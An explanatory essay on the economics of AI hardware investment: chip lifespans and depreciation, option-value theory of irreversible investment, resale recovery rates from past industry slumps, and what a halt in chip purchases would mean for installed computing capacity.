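# How reversible is investment in AI hardware? Depreciation, reuse and the limits of rolling back scaling

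## What it means to reverse an investment in AI chips

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence needs. The best known are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), and Google designs its own, called tensor processing units (TPUs). A central processor (CPU) works through tasks one after the other, while a GPU performs many at once (Deutsche Telekom, *Industrial AI Cloud*, 2025). This makes GPUs better suited to AI, because a model is in practice a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and running it means multiplying big grids of numbers over and over. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) puts the gain in speed over a CPU at several orders of magnitude.

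Accelerators are used for training and inference. Training builds a model by gradually adjusting its parameters as the chips process enormous amounts of data, and inference runs the finished model to answer requests. A large training run needs thousands of chips working in step, and developers want the fastest chips they can get. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) reports an argument from the research firm Alpine Macro that owners can often make up for slow chips in inference by using more of them, because the work splits into separate requests. Developers have made AI more capable largely by using more computing power to develop and run models, which is known as scaling.

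A server holds several accelerators, a rack holds several servers, and a data center holds up to thousands of racks. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* describes a retired cluster that a reseller listed in October 2026. Its layout was typical of its generation, with eight Nvidia A100 chips per server, four servers per rack and 300 racks, for a total of 9,600 chips. Newer designs are much denser. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 fits 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs into a rack that takes up less than a square meter of floor. Carpinelli and colleagues put the rack's cost at about $3 million, or $4.5 million including land, building, electrical systems and cooling.

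So about a third of the money buys things other than computers, and many of those last far longer. *Life Cycle Assessment of Pre-training the Lucie 7B Open-Source Large Language Model* (2026), which estimates the environmental impact of a French language model, assumes that computing hardware lasts 10 years, cooling equipment 20 and power equipment 25. A data center can outlast two generations of chips, so the building can remain in use even if its current chips are removed.

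Four of the hyperscalers, the largest data center owners, spent over $210 billion on capital investment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which gives that figure for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, also reports that they expect to spend $720–740 billion over the full year. Some of that money goes to warehouses and other things unrelated to AI, though Amazon's chief executive said in July that most of his company's $220 billion would go to AI, according to NDTV Profit's *Amazon, Microsoft Double Down On AI Spending, Easing Chip Sector Concerns*. Epoch AI, a research group, puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion a year. With Oracle added to the four, capital spending in the first nine months of 2026 was $556.9 billion and operating cash flow was $542.9 billion, the first time in records going back to 2011 that these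 companies had invested more than their businesses brought in. *Big Tech returns smallest share of cash to shareholders in 15 years* (Murugaboopathy, 2026) notes that reserves, borrowing and share sales in effect covered the payouts to shareholders. Lenders as well as owners now have a stake in whether this investment can be recovered.

### Three senses of "reversible"

Financial reversibility is the extent to which a company can recover what it paid for hardware by selling it. The usual measure is the recovery rate, the sale price as a share of some stated cost.

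An owner may also earn the money back before selling anything. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a fully rented NVL72 rack pays for itself in about a year. That estimate is generous because it uses list prices from October 2025, although large customers often negotiate discounts, and leaves out overheads and the cost of rental management software. A quick payback shows only that the project went well. An owner who wants to leave in the third month still depends on what a buyer will offer.

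Technical reversibility depends on whether the hardware can move to other work. The Munich data center sells computing for simulations and robotics as well as for language models, so its chips have uses outside chatbots. But much of what the industry calls reuse is moving old training chips to inference, which keeps the chips generating revenue without changing the amount of computing power available for AI.

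Political reversibility means that a society can reduce the computing power available for AI, whether by law, by treaty or because buyers stop buying. The right unit here is computing capacity rather than dollars, and analysts often count it in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023.

A bankruptcy shows how the three can differ. Suppose that a neocloud, one of the newer companies whose main business is renting out accelerators, borrows to buy 100 racks at $3 million each and then fails. Its lenders repossess the racks and sell them for 20 cents on the dollar, so $240 million of the $300 million is lost. The buyer rents the racks out for the same kind of AI work, and apart from the weeks in transit the world has as much AI computing as before. That computing may even be cheaper, since the new owner paid a fifth of the original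 price and can profit at rents that would have bankrupted the old one. Digitpatrox describes a similar hypothetical case in which most of the failed company's customers keep running their programs. The Information's *Neocloud Shakeout Looms, and Nvidia Has a Lot to Lose* describes investors worrying in October 2026 about how much debt these companies had taken on.

The opposite combination would occur if a government bought the same racks at full price and crushed them. The owner would lose nothing, but the computing power would be permanently gone.

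Selling a data center site can go differently from selling the machines inside it. When the cryptocurrency miner Poolin went bankrupt in 2026, two of its Texas data center sites drew opening bids of $52 million, and Hut 8, a former bitcoin miner now building AI infrastructure, won with a bid of $140 million. The sale, which was awaiting court approval when The Block's *Hut 8 wins bidding for Poolin’s Texas data centers* (2026) reported it, would add a failed business's sites to the capacity of a growing one.

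### Three lives of one chip

A chip's lifespan can be defined in at least three ways. Its service life is how long it physically works. Its economic life is how long it earns more than it costs to run, including power, cooling, space and repairs. Its accounting life is the number of years over which a company spreads the chip's cost in its accounts.

The lifespan of an AI chip depends on whether it is measured by accounting, economics or physical function, as Nvidia's V100, which went on sale in the late 2010s, shows. Amazon lengthened the accounting life of its servers from three years to four in January 2020, according to SiliconANGLE, so a V100 it bought in 2018 would have been fully depreciated by about 2022. Around 2024, a customer offered the cloud company Scaleway a couple of thousand V100s for free, but Scaleway found that buying H100s would be cheaper once it counted energy and space,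 according to a DataCenterDynamics report cited in ARPU's *GPUs as Collateral*. For Scaleway, the V100's economic life had ended at around six years, if not sooner. *DumpsterCluster* (2026) reports running a 70-billion-parameter language model on second-hand V100s that cost $60 each, some of which may have been eight years old, so the chips' physical life may be eight years or more.

Other records also point to long service lives. GPUs in the French supercomputer Jean Zay are busy 85–94% of the time for five or six years, then move to lighter duty for several more. Alpine Macro's analysts say in Ma's report that Google still runs seven- and eight-year-old TPUs at full utilization. These examples describe chips that survived, and a count of those that failed earlier would be more informative.

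Scaleway and the *DumpsterCluster* researchers reached opposite conclusions about the same model of chip, and neither need have been wrong. Economic life depends on the owner as much as on the silicon. An owner with idle space and nothing better to put in it should keep a chip running as long as

*rent − running cost > 0.*

A new chip rents for far more than it costs to run. At the prices Carpinelli and colleagues collected, CoreWeave, a large neocloud, charged the equivalent of $10.50 an hour for each GPU in an NVL72 rack, while electricity, maintenance and other running costs came to about 30 cents. Rents would have to fall by about 97% before switching the rack off saved money. Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans* points out that when rents fall that far, the chip's residual value approaches zero, however many years remain on its depreciation schedule.

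An owner short of power or floor space faces a harder test. The old chip now occupies a slot that a new one could fill, and it should go once

*new rent − new running cost − yearly cost of buying the new chip > old rent − old running cost,*

with everything measured per slot or per kilowatt. A chip can fail this test while still earning more than its electricity bill. The seller of the eBay cluster said that its racks came out of a hyperscale cloud and still worked, according to Soha's *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán*, which would fit an owner clearing space. The asking price was $59.7 million. The listing closed on October 28 with no confirmed sale, so nobody should mistake that price for a recovery rate.

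Accounting life is less closely tied to the hardware. Under US rules management estimates it, and the accounting guidance that The Dig quotes calls depreciation "a process of allocation, not of valuation". A company that spreads the cost of a $3 million rack evenly over six years records an expense of $500,000 a year and still shows $1.5 million on its balance sheet after three. Scaleway, which assumes three years, would show nothing for the same rack, even though the resale price would be the same. In 2025 Amazon shortened the accounting life of some of its servers while Meta lengthened its own, as the National Law Review noted, and some investors believe that the longer schedules make profits look better.

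### Wear and obsolescence

A chip wears out when heat and electrical stress damage it or the parts around it until it fails. It can also become obsolete while it still works, because newer chips outperform it. According to Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips*, Nvidia's GB200 performs inference four to five times faster than an H100, so an H100 that works as well as it did when new earns less per hour of use.

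Second-hand prices suggest that obsolescence has caused most of the loss in value so far. By March 2026 the V100 had lost 99.4% of its original price, which implies a fall from about $10,000 to $60, and the A100 had lost 84.2%, ending at $1,900. *DumpsterCluster* also fits a curve to these prices, finds that the decline speeds up with age, and attributes this to rapid innovation. The curve alone isn't enough to show that, since a buyer would also pay less for a chip that might fail next year. Obsolescence is the better explanation because the $60 chips still serve a large language model.

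Better software can slow obsolescence. Alpine Macro credits it with making the A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch. A collapse in demand can also end a chip's economic life, even when no better chip is available, by pushing rents below running costs.

Chips become obsolete only if newer, better ones become available. If that supply stopped, old chips would still wear out, but owners would have good reason to keep running machines they would otherwise have scrapped. The ages at which companies retire chips today are therefore a poor guide to how long they would keep them after a halt, and are probably too low.

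### Stock and flow

The installed stock is all the accelerators in working order at a given time. The flow is the new ones that arrive over a period. One line of arithmetic connects them:

*stock next year = stock this year + new chips − chips that fail or that owners retire.*

Spending figures measure purchases over a period, but AI developers use the whole accumulated stock of chips. That stock was already more than 15 million H100-equivalents, according to an early estimate in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*.

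Companies can change the flow fairly quickly. Microsoft cut its 2026 forecast by $5 billion in October because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, according to Fitzgerald, and NDTV Profit reported that data center companies have indicated they could slow their spending if needed. Such changes don't remove working chips from the stock. If the industry adds 80 units of capacity one year and 40 the next, investment has halved, but the stock has still grown by 40 units in the second year, minus any that dropped out of use.

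Rapid growth also keeps the stock young. Suppose that purchases double every year, from 10 units to 20, 40 and then 80, and that every chip works for exactly six years. After the fourth year the owners have 150 units, more than half of them less than a year old. If all purchases stop then, no chips drop out for two years, and the 80 newest are still running five years after the halt. Real chips have no fixed lifespan, and some would fail much earlier. Talk of "rolling back" AI tends to blur the difference between slowing the growth of computing power, holding it level and shrinking it. Buying fewer chips slows growth. To hold computing power level, new chips must only replace what is lost as old ones drop out. To shrink it, they must replace less than that, unless someone takes working chips out of use.

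How much of this spending could anyone undo, and how fast? The economic theory of investment, prices from liquidations and second-hand sales, and the terms of company accounts and loans help show how much money owners could recover. Trials of accelerators in other kinds of computing help show what else the hardware can do. Failure records and models of a production halt help estimate how quickly AI capacity would decline, and the details of proposals for a halt help show whether governments could bring one about. All of these questions depend partly on whether equipment stops working or just changes hands when the money runs out, and earlier busts in semiconductors, cryptocurrency mining and telecoms provide evidence on that.

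## What economic theory says about irreversible investment

The economic theory of irreversible investment deals with financial reversibility, which depends on how far the resale price of equipment falls below its purchase price. Most equipment has some resale price, so few purchases are completely irreversible. The gap between the two prices gives companies a reason to delay buying equipment, and to keep running what they already own even if they regret buying it.

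### The value of waiting

*The Value of Waiting to Invest* (1982) showed why the usual rule, to invest if the expected benefits exceed the cost, is too lenient for an irreversible project. A company that invests today gives up the chance to decide next year, when it will know more. Economists call the value of that chance the option value of waiting, after financial options, which give their holder the right but not the obligation to buy or sell at a set price. In the paper's simulations, under fairly ordinary assumptions, it could be best to wait until the benefits were twice the cost. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck set out the theory systematically in 1994.

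Suppose a project costs 100, whether a company invests this year or next. Next year it will turn out to be worth either 150 or 50, with equal chance. It earns nothing before then, and the interest rate is zero. A company that invests now pays 100 for something worth 100 on average, so its expected gain is 0. A company that waits will invest only if the project turns out to be worth 150. It gains 50 half the time and nothing otherwise, so its expected gain is 25.

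Now suppose that the owner can resell. If the project turns out badly, the owner will sell it whenever the resale price is above 50. The expected gain from investing now is then

*½ × 150 + ½ × (50 or the resale price, whichever is higher) − 100.*

If the resale price is 50 or less, buying now is still worth 0. At a resale price of 80 it is worth 15, and at 100 it is worth 25, the same as waiting. Full reversibility removes the gain from waiting because a buyer who can get all the money back loses nothing by buying too soon.

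For resale prices between 50 and 100, waiting is worth more than buying now by half the difference between 100 and the resale price, which is the chance of a bad outcome multiplied by the loss on resale. The size of the good outcome doesn't affect this gap. If the project could be worth 250 instead of 150, buying now and waiting would both gain an extra 50 on average. Ben Bernanke called this result the "bad news principle" in 1983.

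Abel, Dixit and colleagues (1995), in *Options, the Value of Capital, and Investment*, worked out a more general version, in which the company chooses how much equipment to buy and can later sell some or buy more. Each unit it buys comes with a put option, the right to sell that unit later. Buying the unit also uses up a call option, the right to buy it later instead. The company should keep buying until

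*N = b − γP′ + γC′.*

Here *N* is the present value of what one more unit would earn if the company could never buy or sell again, and *b* is the unit's price. *P′* and *C′* are the values of the put and call options on that unit, and *γ* converts next year's money into today's. The right to resell lowers the return the company needs to justify buying now, while the lost chance to buy later raises it. Each extra dollar of resale price increases the value of buying now by *γ* times the probability that the company will end up selling. In the example that probability is one half, so raising the resale price from 50 to 80 adds 15 to that value.

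A resale price also limits the owner's losses. Once conditions are bad enough that the owner would sell, how much worse they could get makes no difference to the decision to invest. But the resale price can fall just when the owner wants to sell. As Abel and colleagues point out, a steelmaker will want to sell a plant when the steel market is depressed, and no other steelmaker will then pay close to the plant's replacement cost. The same company's office furniture would hold its value better, because buyers outside the steel industry can use it.

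How easily accelerators can be resold depends on why the owner is selling. A neocloud that fails through bad management during a boom will find plenty of buyers for its chips. But if demand for AI falls, most of the likely buyers will be in trouble at the same time as the seller. The example should therefore use the price the owner would get in the bad year, and today's second-hand price may be a poor guide to that.

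Some evidence suggests that companies behave as the theory predicts. *Asset Specificity of Nonfinancial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2022) uses US bankruptcy filings to estimate what share of its cost equipment would recover if sold in each industry. Uncertainty reduced investment more in industries with low recovery rates. The fitted relationship implies that uncertainty would have no effect on investment in assets that recover their full cost, but for fixed assets such as plant and machinery this is an extrapolation, since the average industry recovered 35% and the best only a little over 60%.

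### Why companies buy early anyway

On this theory, uncertainty about AI demand should make companies cautious, yet the largest buyers of AI hardware have sped up their investment. Carpinelli and colleagues report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that after demand grows by about 1,000% a year for two years, it is nearly impossible to forecast the third year.

One reason is that the example assumed waiting was free, which it seldom is. If the project also earned more than 25 in its first year, buying now would be better than waiting, even with no resale value. Waiting is especially expensive for an NVL72 rack because the rack pays for itself quickly. By Carpinelli and colleagues' figures, it rents for at least $6.6 million a year and costs about $0.2 million to run, so a company that could keep it busy would lose about $6.4 million by waiting a year. That is more than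 the $4.5 million it could lose if the rack and its share of the building became worthless the day after the rack arrived.

The trouble is that every other buyer can do the same sum, and the racks they all install will push rents down.

Scarcity is another reason to invest sooner. If the project in the example will cost 130 next year, waiting is worth only 10, and a buyer who could resell for 80 does better by buying now. For AI companies, this applies more to electricity than to chips. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) reports queues of more than five years for a grid connection in some US regions and waits of four to seven years for gas turbines.

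Newkirk and colleagues also estimate the cost of delay. They value each hour that an H100 stands idle at $2.40, a figure from an index of market rents, because a company whose own work was worth less than that should rent the chip out. At that rate, a year's delay would cost a data center with 100,000 GPUs about $2.1 billion. With this cost included, off-grid solar power with batteries is the cheapest option they model in 85% of US locations, although it is rarely the cheapest per unit of electricity. Their estimate of the cost of delay is probably too high for a company that hasn't bought its chips yet, because it counts the whole rent as a loss, with no credit for the money the company still has, and assumes that rents stay at $2.40 for years.

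A buyer who waits a year gets a better chip for the same money, so a company can have little reason to rush its chip purchases even when it has good reason to secure power quickly. But a powered building earns nothing without chips, so in practice companies that rush to secure power also rush to buy chips.

Grenadier (2002) found that competition drastically erodes the value of the option to wait. A company that waits may miss the good outcome because rivals have already supplied the market. If delay cut the good outcome in the example from 150 to 110, waiting would be worth only 5. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) describes the hyperscalers' spending as partly defensive, since a cloud company that doesn't invest may lose customers and partnerships with model developers. It also warns that defensive spending can destroy value if the new capacity earns low returns.

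*Janus-Faced Technological Progress and the Arms Race in the Education of Humans* (2026) takes this idea further. In its model, rewards rise exponentially with skill, so companies invest as much as they can in their AI models, and most of them lose money. However, the model is mainly about people competing through education, and its extension to AI companies is an analogy not supported by company data.

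Rivalry can delay investment as well as hasten it. If a latecomer can copy the leader's methods and buy cheaper computing, each company would prefer that another go first. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) finds that Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft increased their AI-related investment substantially from 2023, while Apple made no comparable jump. Apple has no large cloud business to defend, which would fit the explanation that companies invest to protect their existing businesses, though one exception is weak evidence.

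How easily the spending could stop depends on why companies are buying. A company that buys for the quick payback will stop when rents fall far enough, while one that buys to keep up with its rivals has reason to continue until those rivals stop too.

### When to switch a chip off

Once a company has paid for a chip, the price should no longer affect whether the chip runs. Suppose the chip rents for *R* an hour and costs *c* an hour to run, and that the owner still owes *F* an hour on the loan that paid for it. If the chip runs, the owner ends up with *R − c − F*. If it sits idle, the owner ends up with *−F*. The difference is

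*(R − c − F) − (−F) = R − c.*

The loan cancels out, so the owner should run the chip whenever this difference is positive, even if the purchase as a whole loses money. Selling the chip doesn't change that, because the buyer faces the same choice. For a company that uses its own chips, *R* is whatever the work is worth to it, or the market rent if that is higher.

The rent needed to justify buying a chip can be several times the rent needed to justify running it. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) estimates the hourly cost of a GPU priced at 120,000 yuan, or about $17,000. Spreading the price over three years of continuous use gives 64 cents an hour, and electricity and maintenance add 14 cents. Leaving interest aside, a buyer therefore needs an average rent of at least 78 cents, while an owner should keep the chip running at any rent above 14 cents. If rents settled at 40 cents, owners would keep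 using the GPUs they had, but nobody would buy more.

*Optimal Investment with Costly Reversibility* derives a general rule for companies that can resell their equipment only at a loss. A company should buy when the return on one more unit of equipment rises above an upper limit, sell when it falls below a lower one, and do nothing in between. The range between the two limits widens as the resale price falls.

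A slump could therefore end purchases of new chips without removing any old ones. Poor resale prices could leave the world with either more or fewer chips in the long run. Abel and Eberly (1995), in *The Effects of Irreversibility and Uncertainty on Capital Accumulation*, show that irreversibility makes companies more reluctant to buy equipment, but also leaves them with equipment that they would have sold if they could. Either effect can be larger, so a company that cannot sell its equipment may end up with more of it on average than a company that can sell freely.

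### What a chip is worth

A chip is worth the money it will bring in over the rest of its economic life, after running costs, with later income counting for less:

*value = sum over years t = 1 to T of (rent in year t − running cost) ÷ (1 + r)ᵗ.*

The discount rate *r* reflects the cost of borrowing and the risk, and *T* is the economic life in years. Any scrap value is added separately. The formula does not include the original price.

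If the rent falls by the same fraction *f* each year, the economic life is

*T = ln(rent today ÷ running cost) ÷ −ln(1 − f).*

If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour and costs 40 cents an hour to run, the rent has to fall by 84% before switching the chip off saves money. That takes about 8.2 years if rents fall 20% a year, and 3.6 years if they fall 40%. The dollar values below assume a smoothly falling rent, a customer for every hour and a discount rate of 10%.

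| Yearly fall in rent | Economic life | Value when new | Value after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8.2 years | $44,000 | $14,000 |
| 30% | 5.1 years | $29,000 | $3,500 |
| 40% | 3.6 years | $21,000 | $300 |

The chip does the same work in all three cases. When new, it is worth about twice as much if rents fall slowly as it is if they fall rapidly, and after three years it is worth more than 40 times as much. A modest error in forecasting rents can ruin a lender who is counting on the resale value, though it may do little harm to a buyer who expects a quick payback.

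The formula also explains why second-hand prices can fall faster and faster while rents decline at a steady rate. If running cost is 40 cents, a 20% fall in rent from $2.50 to $2.00 cuts the margin by about a quarter, from $2.10 to $1.60. A later 20% fall, from 50 cents to 40, eliminates the margin entirely. The accelerating decline in V100 and A100 prices that *DumpsterCluster* measured could therefore have happened even if innovation had not sped up.

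If cheaper electricity halved the running cost to 20 cents an hour, the chip's economic life would increase by 3.1 years with rents falling 20% a year, but by only 1.4 years with rents falling 40% a year. A shortage of space or power can have a larger effect, by shortening the chip's economic life. Suppose a new chip in the same slot would earn 60 cents an hour after all its costs, including its purchase. An owner who keeps the old chip forgoes those 60 cents and pays 40 cents in running costs, so the old chip should be replaced once its rent drops below $1.00 an hour. With rents falling 20% a year, that happens after 4.1 years instead of 8.2.

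*Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* offers a simpler yearly test for a hyperscaler's investment:

*AI revenue ≥ capital spending ÷ useful life + operating cost + cost of capital × invested capital.*

For Carpinelli and colleagues' $4.5 million rack, a four-year life and a 10% cost of capital would require revenue of about $1.8 million a year. A rack that rents for $6.6 million in its first year easily passes this test. If rents then fall 40% a year, it fails in its fourth year, when it brings in about $1.4 million. By then it has brought in nearly $13 million, and with a running cost of $0.2 million it should certainly stay on. The test is useful for judging a new purchase, but it does not predict when an old rack will be switched off.

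### When rivals' progress destroys value

The calculations above simply assume a rate at which rents fall. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital*, try to derive a rate of depreciation from competition between AI companies. Economists call such a rate endogenous, meaning that it results from what happens inside the model. The capital in this case is a trained AI model. Customers compare suppliers on capability and price, so one company's AI model loses value when a rival's improves, even though the first works as well as it ever did. Zhang and Zhang write the yearly rate as

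*depreciation = δ₀ + δ₁ × frontier growth + δ₂ × gap.*

*δ₀* is ordinary wear and upkeep, set at 8%. Frontier growth is how fast the best available technology improves, set at 10% a year. The gap measures how far a company trails the leader, and is zero for the leader. *δ₁* determines how much value a company loses by standing still, and *δ₂* how much it loses by falling behind. In the simulation, four equal companies start with depreciation of about 23% a year. When one of them starts investing 50% more intensively in research, depreciation at the other three rises above 40%.

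These numbers are not well supported. Zhang and Zhang's formula for *δ₁*, with the inputs they chose, gives about 2.9, which would mean depreciation of about 37% a year even for the leader. The 23% figure requires a *δ₁* of 1.5. They also report that when a leader stops investing, its market share falls from 25% to almost nothing within three years, but a decay rate of 23% a year would leave it with about half its share. Because the simulation uses the same equations as the theory, any agreement between them is weak evidence about real companies.

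The result also doesn't carry over directly to hardware, because if a company's AI model becomes worthless, its chips can run a competitor's model. This distinction is central to the economic model in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), where the trained AI model and the brand are scarce but anyone can rent similar accelerators, so competition drives down the return on the hardware. That may be right in the long run, but it's hard to reconcile with a rack that pays for itself within a year. A shortage of chips probably explains why the return has stayed so high.

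A similar mechanism does apply to chips, driven by better chips instead of better AI models. If new accelerators halve the price of a token, the small unit of text by which developers measure and sell AI output, an old chip that produces as many tokens as before will earn half as much.

Another of Zhang and Zhang's results suggests that this could take a while. In their simulation, each 1% fall in price raises token use by 1.42%, because customers switch to more elaborate programs that use more tokens. If that held for large price changes, the industry would need to supply about 2.7 times as many tokens to halve the price. The source of the savings also matters. If better software doubled the output of every chip, old ones included, and so halved the price, an old chip would earn as much as before and demand for chips would rise by about a third.

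The assumption that matters most for a halt is that the frontier advances by 10% a year whatever the companies do. But chip buyers help set that pace. Each new accelerator adds to supply and lowers the rent on older ones, so the industry partly determines its own rate of depreciation. If only one company stops buying, its old chips keep losing value as its rivals install new ones. If every company stopped at once and demand held up, rents might not fall.

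### What only data can settle

In theory, more uncertainty can make companies buy either more or less, depending on which of two effects is larger. Abel and colleagues show that uncertainty raises the value of being able to resell, which favors buying now, and the value of being able to buy later, which favors waiting.

We can't tell from the rush to buy chips how much buyers expect to resell them for. A company would buy now if it were confident of reselling them, but also if it expected to recover nothing and feared falling behind its rivals more than losing the money.

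The answers depend heavily on how fast rents fall and on how much an owner could sell a chip for in a bad year. At the 35% recovery rate that Kermani and Ma found for the average industry, the right to resell would be worth nothing in the example, because an owner would rather keep a project worth 50 than sell it for 35. The value of that right depends on the resale price relative to what the asset can still earn. In an AI slump both would fall, and we can't tell from boom prices which would fall further.

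## What equipment fetched when other industries shrank

The AI industry has not yet had a slump in which many companies had to sell at once, so it is hard to know how much a chip would fetch in one. Other industries have had such slumps. One study followed the machinery from aircraft plants that closed in the 1990s, and another collected estimates of what bankrupt companies' assets would fetch. In both, sellers stood to lose most of their equipment's value, although the studies define that value differently.

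### Three aerospace plants

US defense purchases of aerospace equipment rose 225% between 1977 and 1988, after inflation, and had fallen back to their 1977 level by 1995. In *Displaced Capital*, Ramey and Shapiro (2001) tracked equipment sales at three large plants in southern California that closed or wound down as a result. The plants sold more than 20,000 lots, from machine tools to cafeteria chairs, and 1,207 buyers paid $18.7 million in all.

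Ramey and Shapiro could measure the loss only for the more valuable items at one plant, because the other items' original prices weren't available. They adjusted the prices they had for inflation and subtracted estimated normal depreciation with age. Across 127 items, the plant recovered 28 cents per dollar of the resulting replacement cost. They estimated that a 16-year-old machine, about the average age, had already lost two-thirds of its value to aging, so the plant would have recovered only about 9 cents per inflation-adjusted dollar it had originally paid.

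Specialized equipment lost the most value. A forklift bought new for $100,000 and resold at once would have fetched $59,000, a machine tool about $38,000, and a profiler $17,000. Profilers are machines at least 75 feet long that cut large pieces of wing and fuselage. The *Wall Street Journal* described one that cost $5 million new and sold at auction for $2,500.

These prices were probably low because buyers outside aerospace had no use for much of what the equipment could do. One company bought a wind tunnel capable of 270 miles per hour and rented it out for $900 an hour to customers such as bicycle helmet designers, most of whom needed only low speeds. Obsolescence doesn't explain the prices. Industry sources told Ramey and Shapiro that this kind of machinery had advanced little, and that owners could add the main improvement, computer control, to old machines. The quality of the equipment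 chosen for sale doesn't explain them either, since the plants were selling everything.

Other aerospace companies could make fuller use of the equipment. They bought 24% of it by value, about 30 times their industry's share of national equipment investment. They paid about 40% more than outsiders for comparable items, and about twice as much for nearly new machine tools. Their industry was shrinking at the time, so the premium would probably have been larger in normal times.

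Finding those buyers took time and money. One plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months arranging private sales before auctioning the rest, and 32% of the plant's equipment went to aerospace companies. Another plant's owner was heavily in debt and used only auctions, and 4.6% of that plant's equipment went to aerospace companies. Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference to the second owner's impatience, since the two plants' equipment seemed similar.

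The sales came at the end of a long decline. At the plant with the best records, production and employment fell by about 75% over four years, and equipment sales began about 13 months after the decision to close. In an earlier slump, one of the plants had run at very low output for almost a decade without selling its machinery. Keeping the machinery may have been sensible, given how little it would have fetched, and it matches the theory's prediction that owners will keep equipment they wouldn't buy again.

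Aerospace may even be a favorable case. An auction expert rated industries from 0 to 10 on how easily their equipment could be sold to other sectors, and gave aerospace a 10 and steel a 2.

### Four hundred bankruptcies

A US company that reorganizes under Chapter 11 has to estimate what its assets would bring if it closed and sold them, typically over six months to a year. Kermani and Ma collected about 400 of these estimates from cases filed between 2000 and 2018. Most come from professional appraisers who also run liquidations, but the estimates are still forecasts, and a company that wants to stay open has some reason to make liquidation look unattractive. They agree fairly well with actual sales where both exist. For aerospace machinery, the estimates average 32%, close to the 28% from the plant auctions.

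The 35% average for fixed assets covers a range from 4% at car dealers to 62% in transportation services. Some retailers have low figures because they rent their premises, so much of what they own is shop fittings designed for one space. Business services, which includes data processing, is probably the closest category to a neocloud, and its average is 31%. Payne-Mann and Sloan (2026), in *Intangible Asset Specificity*, rechecked the data and disputed the figures for intangible assets such as patents, but not the 35% for fixed assets. They also found that about half the industry averages are based on fewer than five companies, so a gap of a few points between two industries means little.

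Three physical attributes explain nearly 40% of the variation between industries:

- **Mobility**, which Kermani and Ma measure by the cost of transporting equipment as a share of the cost of producing it. If transport were free, the average recovery rate would rise by 12 percentage points.
- **Customization**, measured by the share of design in production costs. Removing it would add 58 points.
- **Durability**, measured by the depreciation rate. Equipment that ages quickly loses value while the seller looks for a buyer. If it didn't depreciate at all, recovery would rise by 11 points.

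The fitted recovery rate is slightly above 100% when all three obstacles are absent. No industry comes close to that, so the exact figure means little, but customization clearly matters most.

Business conditions mattered much less. Recovery rates were only about 1.5 points higher when an industry's sales grew 10 percentage points faster, and about 2 points lower when its debt rose by 10 points relative to its assets. Kermani and Ma found effects of similar size in more than 80,000 actual auctions of construction equipment between 1994 and 2013, a period that includes the US housing crash. This suggests that the effects were not small merely because appraisers smoothed out the bad years.

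This is the best evidence that a slump wouldn't ruin resale prices. But a digger can be sold to a road project or to another country when housebuilding stops, while AI chips have fewer other buyers if demand for AI falls everywhere. *Asset Specificity of Non-Financial Firms* (Kermani and Ma, 2020), an earlier draft of the same research, also reports that economic conditions affected recovery rates most where equipment was not specific to one company. Standard chips could therefore hold their value better than custom ones in normal times but be more exposed to a downturn.

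### Two different denominators

The 28% and 35% figures are not directly comparable because they have different denominators. Ramey and Shapiro divide the sale price by replacement cost, which they estimate from the original price, inflation and age. Kermani and Ma divide it by net book value, the original cost minus recorded depreciation. For example, a company that recovers 35% of net book value on machinery it has half written off gets back 17.5% of what it paid.

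For chips the choice matters even more. Suppose that an owner sells a $3 million rack after three years for $600,000:

| Denominator | Amount | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original price | $3 million | 20% |
| Book value, six-year accounting life | $1.5 million | 40% |
| Cost of new hardware with the same computing power, if that has fallen to $1 million | $1 million | 60% |
| Book value, four-year accounting life | $750,000 | 80% |

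The third row is closest to Ramey and Shapiro's method, before their allowance for age. The owner's loss is the same in every row.

Write-downs can distort book values further. The highest recovery rate for fixed assets in the bankruptcy data is 123%, for the oil and gas company PetroQuest Energy. According to Payne-Mann and Sloan, it had written down its properties heavily when energy prices fell, and prices then partly recovered. A neocloud that wrote down its chips just before going bankrupt could likewise report a high recovery rate, even though its lenders would be no better off. Lenders should compare the sale price with the outstanding debt.

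### When the best buyers are short of money

A steelmaker that sells a plant in a slump is likely to get less than the plant is worth in its best use. Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *Liquidation Values and Debt Capacity*, attribute the low price to the buyers' finances. Other companies in the industry can usually do most with the equipment, but they are likely to be short of money at the same time.

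Suppose another neocloud could earn $2 million from a used rack but can raise only $500,000, while a university could use it for research worth $600,000. The university can outbid the neocloud by paying little more than $500,000. If the neocloud could borrow freely, the seller might get close to $2 million for the same rack.

Evidence from airlines supports this. Todd Pulvino found that airlines short of money sold their used aircraft for less and were more likely to sell them to financial institutions. At Ramey and Shapiro's request, he also ran a version of their analysis on 391 aircraft sales from 1978 to 1991, when the airline industry was growing. He found that the aircraft sold for close to their full replacement cost, after allowing for age. Business conditions can't explain the whole gap between that result and the 28 cents, because aircraft are among the easiest assets to move from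 one company to another. Still, the result suggests that a company selling alone in a growing industry can lose very little.

The Block reported that when Poolin sold its Texas sites, the losing bidders included a company acting for the AI infrastructure firm Fluidstack. Such competition helps explain the high price.

Debt would make a general slump worse. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* estimates that specialist computing providers have borrowed about $35 billion against GPUs and other assets, and warns that many chips could reach the market at once if several large AI labs stopped paying. In a separate $35 billion deal to finance Broadcom chips for Anthropic, Broadcom has promised to cover lenders if the chips sell for less than the debt. That guarantee may not help much, because Broadcom's business depends on selling AI chips and would be weakest in the conditions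 that would trigger it.

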